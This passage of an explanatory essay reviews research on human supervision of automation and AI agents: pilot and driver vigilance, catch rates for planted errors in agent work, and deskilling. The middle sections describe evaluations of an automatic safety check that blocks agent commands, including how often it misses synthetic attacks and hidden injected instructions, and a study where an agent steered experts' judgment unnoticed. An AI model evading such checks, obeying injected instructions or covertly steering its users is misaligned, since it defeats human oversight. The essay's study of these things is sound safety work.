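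Without feedback, the effect can shrink or vanish. In an experiment by Song and Wolfe on spotting road hazards, rare hazards made people more reluctant to report them only if they got feedback. In some tasks where people sort items into categories, the effect reverses, and people start to count borderline examples of a category as clear ones become rare. An engineer who hardly ever sees a dangerous change might start to worry about slightly untidy ones.

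It isn't obvious which of these situations an operator is in. Nobody tells the engineer after each approval whether the change was correct, so the laboratory experiments with feedback may exaggerate her problem. But she sees that the servers are still running and may take this as confirmation that she was right to approve.

### Other work and other thoughts

In the 1993 flight simulation, people noticed failures well when monitoring was their only job. A later study of pilots by Casner and Schooler suggests that this doesn't last. According to UC Santa Barbara, the researchers had pilots monitor a flight and sometimes interrupted them with other tasks. The interruptions could make pilots miss important events, but without interruptions, their minds wandered. When asked at intervals what they were thinking about, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the task up to 50 percent of the time.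 Overall, they missed 25 percent of the altitude crossings they were supposed to monitor.

The two studies used different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Watching for malfunctions in a half-hour experiment may hold a volunteer's attention better than a routine flight holds a pilot's. Together, the studies suggest that an employer can't fix the problem just by taking away an operator's other tasks, because the operator's mind will still wander.

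The pilots tried to let their minds wander only when they had less to do. This is reasonable if trouble comes mainly at busy times, as it often does when pilots fly by hand, but an automated system can fail just as easily during a quiet stretch.

### Four weeks in a partly automated car

Partial automation controls a car's speed and steering while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The driver's job resembles that of an operator who lets an agent run and interrupts it if something looks wrong, but the driver may have only a second or two to react.

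*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten volunteers who borrowed a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which also steers to keep the car centered in its lane. The longer volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. When they used cruise control alone and still had to steer, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

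A larger follow-up added two more groups. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed video of 29 drivers on motorway-type roads, including the original ten as group A. They counted how often drivers did something else that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming:

| | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
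|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it for the first two weeks, presumably because they were watching an unfamiliar system. By the last two weeks, they were more distracted with it. In group B, the average spell of distraction lengthened from 6 to 20 seconds. At the study's average speed of 62 miles an hour, a car travels about a third of a mile in 20 seconds.

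These percentages come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for one hour in total and group B for 36 minutes, so one distracted driver could have changed the results considerably. The rise in group B was statistically significant, but the odds could have gone up by as little as 20 percent or as much as a factor of almost 16. In group A, the rise in overall distraction was not significant.

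The figures for taking both hands off the wheel are similarly uncertain. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, ran these studies with MIT. Its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), after a correction for errors in the video data, reports that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 analysis, the odds were about 17 times those for manual driving in the same weeks, but about 10 times those for the first two weeks of Pilot Assist. Even then, group A drivers had both hands off for only 6.2 percent of the time they used the system, and group B drivers practically never did.

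Group C is the best documented, with almost 26 hours of Pilot Assist, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They drove more on motorways than the other groups and used newer software. In training, researchers emphasised the system's benefits to group C but told groups A and B mainly about its limits. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that heavy use on roads where the system works well may make people stop watching sooner. That is plausible, but these data can't separate this effect from those of the training or the software.

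Reagan and colleagues cite several other studies with similar results, in which drivers using partial automation on ordinary roads spent significantly more time looking down or around the inside of the car.

#### Learning to satisfy the reminder

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. A second study, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), followed 14 people as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. If the car detected no force on the steering wheel for a while, it displayed a reminder. Drivers could dismiss it by turning the wheel slightly or tapping a control. If they did nothing, the warnings escalated.

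The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and got 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, but escalations fell by 64 percent as drivers learned to respond in time. Drivers also became more likely to look away, do other things and take both hands off the wheel in the seconds around each reminder.

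If Tesla had measured only how quickly drivers responded, it would have concluded that they were becoming more attentive. A company that judges its operators by how quickly they answer approval prompts could make the same mistake.

### When is rare checking a mistake?

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers use the word "complacent" too freely. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they objected that calling operators complacent blames them for missing a signal when the system's design may be at fault. They also pointed out that someone who rarely checks a reliable system may be dividing her attention exactly as she should, and will still sometimes miss a failure. A missed failure alone therefore doesn't prove that she checked too little.

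The argument comes from the theory of how people should watch several instruments at once. Looking at one gauge takes time away from the others, so an ideal observer looks most often at the gauges that change fastest and hardly ever at one that stays still. People who watch several gauges do roughly this.

A simple model shows how far the argument goes. Suppose a system fails at a rate of λ times an hour, each hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs k, and each check costs c. If an operator checks every T hours, a failure lasts T/2 hours on average before she finds it, so her total cost per hour is

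c/T + λkT/2

This is lowest when

T = √(2c / λk)

Suppose a check costs $5, an unnoticed failure costs $1,000 an hour, and the system fails once in 1,000 hours. The operator should check about every 3.2 hours. If the system becomes a hundred times as reliable, the operator should check a tenth as often, or about every 32 hours.

Now suppose a researcher plants a failure that is visible for only one hour. The operator has about a 32 percent chance of catching it with the less reliable system and a 3 percent chance with the more reliable one, even though she follows the best policy with both.

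To show that people are complacent, researchers have to work out how often an ideal operator would have looked. To do that, they have to set the failure rate and the losses from checking and from missing a failure, and give participants a fair chance to learn them. They also have to record what participants looked at, for example by tracking their eyes or logging which files they opened. If participants looked less often than the ideal operator would have, they were complacent. If they looked often enough and still missed the failure, they either happened to look at the wrong times or saw it and didn't recognise it, and telling them to check more would do little good.

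Most of the evidence in this section falls short of that standard. Bailey's test, with a single failure in three sessions, is realistic, but an ideal operator would be most likely to miss that kind of failure too. The 1993 flight simulation is stronger evidence. An ideal operator should check automation that is always poor more than automation that is poor only half the time, yet Parasuraman and colleagues found worse detection with constant reliability in general.

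The driving studies recorded behaviour directly, but nobody calculated how much attention would have been enough. Drivers were also distracted for 10 to 19 percent of the time when driving manually. But partial automation relies on the driver to spot unexpected objects, and making a phone call or eating matters much less than avoiding a crash, so being distracted for a third of the time is very likely too much.

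Crash investigations alone can't show how dangerous driver disengagement is, because they don't cover the times when drivers were equally disengaged and nothing happened. This limits what we can conclude from Reagan's 2020 statement that investigators had identified disengagement as a major factor in every fatal crash involving partial automation that the institute had seen them examine.

#### What the criticism leaves out

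In the model, the operator knows the failure rate, and the rate never changes. But by the rule of three, 1,000 changes without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. An engineer who checks as if it were 1 in 100,000 is relying on something other than her record. The rate can also change. Checking could show her that an update had made the agent worse, so a check can be worthwhile even when it is unlikely to find an error.

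A British railway incident shows how to judge a decision by the evidence behind it and not by how it turned out. In May 2015, a team of track workers near Doncaster had a near miss while walking back from a work site with trains still running. They could have had the line blocked, but they had made the same walk without trouble earlier that day and assumed it would be fine after lunch. The whole team later agreed that complacency had played a part. That seems fair, because they could learn almost nothing from one uneventful walk about a danger that could kill someone. The decision would have been just as poor if no train had come.

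The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance describes, would drop the word "complacency" and ask instead whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. If the engineer didn't know that the agent was weak at firewall rules, her employer can tell her, but if she knew and approved them unread because sixty more prompts were waiting, the employer has to change her workload.

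### Which of these mechanisms should apply to AI agents?

The vigilance decrement depends on how the operator supervises. The double step in Mackworth's clock test was over in a moment, whereas an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, so a brief lapse of attention delays the work but needn't let an error through. An operator who watches an agent work and interrupts when necessary may look back too late to stop it from deleting a file. People who switch off prompts as they gain experience are therefore moving towards the kind of work in which attention declines fastest.

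The finding about competing tasks probably applies best to AI agents. Operators often run several agents at once, and at Anthropic those agents spend most of their time waiting for someone to answer. The operators' work is much more like the flight simulation in which people neglected the automation while steering and managing fuel than the version in which they only had to monitor it.

Variable automation kept participants alert in that experiment, but only because they could see some of the failures. An agent's uneven performance may not keep operators alert if its worst mistakes stay hidden for months, because it will seem just as steady as an agent that doesn't make them.

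The low-prevalence effect should apply most strongly when an operator can recognise an error on sight, such as a command that deletes a production database. She knows what to look for, rarely sees it, and is ready to approve. The image-search experiments are weaker evidence about errors such as a firewall rule that looks tidy but lets in the wrong traffic, because she has to work out what the rule does before she can see that it is wrong.

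For code of that kind, rarity may not be the main problem. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants often missed hidden defects, even though the defects were common and nobody had seen months of good results that could make them complacent. Programmers can at least run the code, but someone who uses an agent to summarize a contract, probably to avoid reading it, has to read it anyway to find a clause the agent left out.

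## How often do people catch an AI agent's mistakes?

In 2026, several research teams gave people an agent's work containing known errors and counted how many of the errors they caught. Catch rates ranged from 5 to 88 percent, depending largely on how rare the errors were, whether people expected them, and how hard they were to recognise. These studies lasted minutes or hours, so they show how well people check in a given situation but not how their checking changes over months of use.

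### One dangerous command per session

For an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) stopped the command.

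Anthropic put the same commands through the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped 6 that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
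| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed. They caught 6, probably because some commands have no obvious signs of harm for either to detect. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 percent), hardly more than the check alone.

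Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, one of the companies using it, include at least one block. Nobody has reported how many of those blocks were mistaken.

Outside firms have also tested the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with malicious instructions hidden in the material it read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so this result is better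 evidence of the models' own resistance than of the check's effectiveness.

The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts any version of the check could stop an agent from installing a malicious package if the project's own instructions say to use it.

#### How far does the 13.6 percent carry over?

With 1,053 people, the margin of error from chance is about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether people at work behave like these testers.

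The testers had little reason to be careful. The code wasn't theirs, and they would have lost nothing if a command had wiped a test environment. An engineer who could lose her own company's database might well check commands more carefully. It is also unclear how many of the testers could recognise a dangerous command, since Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in one place and "paid developers" in another.

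Other features of the experiment probably raised the catch rate. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the worst errors by the server engineer's agent may be firewall rules that look tidy. The testers also had only one session, while the engineer has had months of good results, which make her less attentive.

Each tester saw only one planted error, so the results can't show how catch rates vary between people. Everyone might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or a seventh of people might catch nearly all of them and the rest none. In the second case, a company could greatly improve its reviews by choosing its reviewers well.

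Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They may have become less attentive, but Anthropic did not randomly assign people to long and short sessions. Someone who approves everything quickly gets through more prompts, so the hastiest testers may be overrepresented at the end. If half of the testers were careful and caught 31 percent of dangerous commands, and the other half caught 3 percent, the overall catch rate would be 17 percent. It would drop to 5 percent if only 7 percent of those who reached the fiftieth prompt were careful, even if nobody's attention had changed. A change that large in the mix of testers seems unlikely, so attention probably did fall somewhat, and shorter sessions would help with that part of the decline but not with the part caused by hasty testers.

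Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that auto mode was becoming the default. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too wide for a small bias to explain. But if the test used the kind of commands the check was built to stop, the result would overstate how well the check works.

### A game where players expect threats

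People catch problems much more often when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

| Kind of threat | Catch rate |
|---|---|
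| Obviously destructive, such as deleting every file on the computer | 88% |
| Lasting changes, such as adding a scheduled task | 76% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 67% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 65% |

The threat players missed most often was a request to run a script called "analyze", which 65 percent approved. The agent's log, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. Players missed the three threats hidden in scripts like this 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for other attempts to send data out or run unknown code. Many people seem to have stopped reading when they saw a familiar name.

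Players also blocked many safe commands. They refused 45 percent of routine requests to clear old build files and 59 percent of requests to fetch packages from a company's internal server. Around 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Seven percent of players approved everything. A typical game contained three or four threats, so even a perfect score isn't strong evidence of skill.

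#### Why the players did so much better

Players caught 88 percent of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of commands that were also supposed to be clearly dangerous. The rarity of dangerous commands in the testers' task can explain part of the difference. In the image-search experiments described earlier, making targets rare reduced catch rates from 90 percent to between 60 and 70 percent. A similar fall would still leave the players catching well over half of the destructive commands. Rarity may have had a stronger effect on the testers, though, because each saw only one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 harmless ones.

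Players also knew that some commands were threats and that the goal of the game was to find them, while Anthropic's testers had coding tasks to finish and each prompt delayed them.

The rarity of threats and the lack of a warning could both make people readier to approve commands without making them worse at recognising danger. For example, a player might stop 66 percent of threats and 25 percent of safe commands. (The 25 percent is a guess, since Wauters gives block rates only for individual safe commands.) If her criterion, the strength of evidence she needs before stopping a command, rose by 1.5 standard deviations, she would stop only 14 percent of threats and 1.5 percent of safe commands. Her ability to tell them apart, d′, would be 1.1 in both cases.

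The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much the rarity of errors and the presence of warnings each contribute. Researchers would have to vary the two separately, with the same commands and the same kind of participants. The server engineer is more like the testers because her agent's serious errors are rare and nobody warns her when one is coming. Unlike the testers, she knows the servers and will have to repair them.

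### Mistakes that take work to find

Many of an agent's errors are harder to find than a destructive command, because the work looks fine until someone tests the right thing.

In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required automatic tests. But in 23 of those cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code.

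In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the total should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases. In five of those they didn't realise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

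More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent, and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of using agents did no better, so the engineer may not get better at finding her agent's errors just by working with it for longer.

Expecting errors seems to have helped here too, though practice may also have contributed. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second. One said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Such caution may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task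 correctly in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, so it needs testing with a larger group.

Office workers checking an agent's research had similar difficulty. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports a study in which 12 employees of a technology company judged a web-browsing agent's finished answers. Two thirds of the answers were wrong, and participants recognised between 39 and 65 percent of those, depending on how the screen presented the agent's work. They did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and many who accepted a wrong answer said the process looked reasonable. The displays came with different questions, so some of the gap may be due to harder questions.

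In an earlier study from the same paper, people used the agent to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". Because people may notice an error and still let it through, a catch rate should count only the errors they stop.

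Careful checking also leaves less time for finishing the work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) studied 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. The study didn't plant errors, so it can't give a catch rate, but it shows that a manager who counts only completed tasks would reward the people more likely to produce invalid solutions.

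### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical researchers have run similar tests with AI systems that only advise doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

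Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 and 46 percent correctly. Each gap may partly reflect help from correct suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones. But after only ten correct suggestions, even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong one.

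People can make worse decisions with bad AI advice than with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect support made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. The effect can also depend on the doctor's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

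These results weaken the case for treating a human check as an independent second opinion. If a radiologist sees the AI's suggestion before forming her own view, the suggestion partly shapes the view she checks it against. An engineer has the same problem when she reads the agent's explanation of a firewall rule before the rule itself.

### When neither answer is wrong

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The study, which Anthropic summarises in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), focused on decisions with more than one reasonable answer. Fifty analysts who specialised in causal inference, which uses statistics to work out what caused what, worked with Claude Code for about an hour. They evaluated an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative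 and recommended whether to expand or end it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an analysis that involved four methodological decisions, each with two defensible options. Analysts could measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, compare farms' results directly or compare how they changed, assess all members or only enrolled farms, and weight farms equally or by production. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation, and the agent had instructions to argue honestly for that option.

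On the four methodological decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

Most of the analysts didn't mention this influence when they justified their choices. Although 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

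Because both options were defensible, this experiment measured deference, not error. An analyst with no strong view may reasonably accept a competent colleague's suggestion. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39 percent of the decisions. But when they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 percent of the time. Some may have switched because the argument was good, though a coin flip had decided which argument they heard.

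The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069), but a gap this large could fairly easily arise by chance. The agent may have had more influence through the earlier steps. The way it leaned on the four methodological decisions was enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, and with 50 people the difference is about ten correct predictions.

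People may defer less in ordinary work than they did in this study, where the analysts were new to farming, nearly a third had two years' experience or less, and the agent had been told to take a side. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) points out that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence on matters they care about. Another limitation is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

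Working with the agent also had benefits. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. The group without AI was small, and it is unclear how its members were chosen. But if the difference in error rates is even roughly right, an employer could accept a lot of deference to the agent in exchange for far fewer mistakes.

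### What a check is worth

The catch rates can go into the checking rule from earlier. In the example there, an unchecked change carried an expected loss of $20, and a check saves that amount multiplied by the catch rate:

| Situation | Catch rate | Saved per check |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarned testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $1.00 |
| Unwarned testers, overall | 13.6% | $2.72 |
| Programmers checking for hidden defects | 39% | $7.80 |
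| Game players who expect threats | 66% | $13.20 |
| The same players, with obviously destructive commands | 88% | $17.60 |

At $5 a check, the testers' reviews would lose money and the others would pay for themselves. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a tester's two-second glance costs only about 6 cents, so even a 5 percent catch rate is worthwhile, provided the interruption does little to disrupt her other work. The danger is that her manager counts the glance as a review and lets the agent do riskier work because of it. The 39 percent catch rate is less cost-effective than it looks, since participants who dealt with a hidden defect spent almost 11 minutes on the task.

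A human check adds much less when an automatic check comes first. In Anthropic's experiment, adding the testers' review to the automatic check would have stopped 6 more commands in 1,053. At that rate, human review saves 11 cents on a change with an expected loss of $20. To save $5, the expected loss would have to be about $880. Few routine changes carry that much risk, but a firewall rule with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 million breach has an expected loss of $2,000. This supports Anthropic's advice to keep personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems. An engineer who reviewed only those changes would probably also catch more than testers who had to answer every prompt.

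The rule doesn't apply to judgement calls like those in the farming study, where there is no error to catch and an employer wants a second analyst's independent opinion. If people working alone would split evenly between two options, two analysts would agree half the time. If both use an agent that leans the same way, and each follows it 86 percent of the time, they will agree 76 percent of the time. They will agree on all four decisions 33 percent of the time instead of 6 percent. In practice, the agent is likely to lean the same way for both analysts, because KIberblick reports that it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs when nobody told it which side to take. A manager who asks a second analyst to confirm the first one's work may therefore mostly be getting the agent's opinion again.

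## What happens to operators' skills when automation does the work?

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of the coding agent's hidden defects than beginners did. Operators seem to need some skill at the work to catch an agent's mistakes, but they get less practice once the agent does it. Nobody appears to have tested people's skills before and after months of supervising an AI agent, so the evidence comes from pilots, doctors, accountants, and people who learned something new with a chatbot's help.

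### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

An operator who takes over from automation needs skills she no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. After long enough watching the automation, a once-experienced operator may perform like a beginner. She will also mostly take over when something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than average. She may struggle to tell whether a strange reading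 comes from the fault or from her own clumsy corrections.

Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people retrieve it more easily if they use it often. They also learn by trying things and seeing what happens, so Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. This leads to the paper's best-known irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training because their operators rarely have to step in.

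A company automates decisions because a computer makes them better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", but that is too strong for much of an agent's work, because checking can be easier than doing. The engineer with the server agent can check a forty-line firewall change without being able to write it as fast as the agent does. She can try to reach the customer database from outside, but she has to know to run that test.

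### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Bainbridge noted a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills gained through years of manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills. Medical researchers call the loss of an existing skill *deskilling* and the failure to develop one *never-skilling*. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits both terms to Berzin and Topol, along with *mis-skilling*, which means learning an AI system's errors as if they were correct.

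Suppose the engineer wrote firewall rules for ten years before her company bought the agent, while a colleague who joined afterwards has only approved the agent's rules. Both miss the same bad rule. A few days of practice would probably restore much of the engineer's skill, but her colleague never learned to write the rules himself. If he has learned from the agent what a normal configuration looks like, and the agent routinely gives programs more access than they need, he may also think a bad rule is good.

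One person can lose some skills and never learn others. The engineer may be rusty at firewall rules and a novice at database migrations, and a doctor with decades of experience may never have learned to recognise a rare condition.

To show that an operator has lost a skill, researchers have to compare her with her earlier self, whereas showing that she never acquired it requires comparing her with similar people who learned without the AI.

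### What pilots forget

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, keeping track of steps and recognising abnormal situations.

Automation does much of the flying for airline pilots. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours, with and without automated systems. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director tells pilots which control inputs to make). Even so, the group's hand-flying skills were mostly intact.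 The main exception was speed control after an abandoned landing, where the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the hand-flown conditions.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment. The serious errors happened when they didn't consult the chart, work out where they were, and decide what to do next.

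Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would normally announce them:

| Faulty reading | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Left the assigned path or neared a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Heading | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% |
| Airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many still followed the faulty instrument. During the airspeed fault, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling readings in regular training did no better.

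The study tested each pilot only once, so their skill before they used automation is unknown, and some may never have been good at diagnosing odd faults. The copilot was also told not to help, whereas a real copilot would have helped. But the contrast between hand-flying and navigation is hard to explain by general rustiness, and the same contrast appeared in the 1971 results.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). The study had only 16 pilots, so these correlations are imprecise. The researchers measured mind-wandering on the same day as the errors, so a pilot who was tired that day might have scored badly on both.

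An engineer who supervises a server agent has hardly any manual skills to preserve. Her work is almost all diagnosis and planning, the kind of skill that faded in both studies. Research on skill decay in general finds larger losses in tasks that require more mental effort, according to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper.

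### Does AI make doctors worse at finding polyps?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

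The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so other changes that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says that this heavier workload could have lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues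 adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long doctors spent looking. They also acknowledge that regression to the mean may partly explain why detection rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI, also below the 28.4 percent they had found without AI a few months earlier, although this gap could be due to chance. If they had only made less effort on days when the software was off, detection should have held up on days when it was on. A loss of skill, a rushed schedule, or different patients may have lowered detection on both kinds of day.

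Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is that doctors become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without the AI, which is also closer to a change of habit than to forgetting. Patients are no better off either way, but a habit is probably quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

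A later trial in Norway found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. This is how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
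| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. The Norwegian trial also counted only larger polyps, and the Polish doctors may mostly have missed smaller growths, since the number of advanced adenomas they found per examination didn't fall. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

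Because the Norwegian trial lasted more than three years, inexperienced doctors would normally have improved during it, which could hide some harm from the AI. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after clinics introduced AI. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

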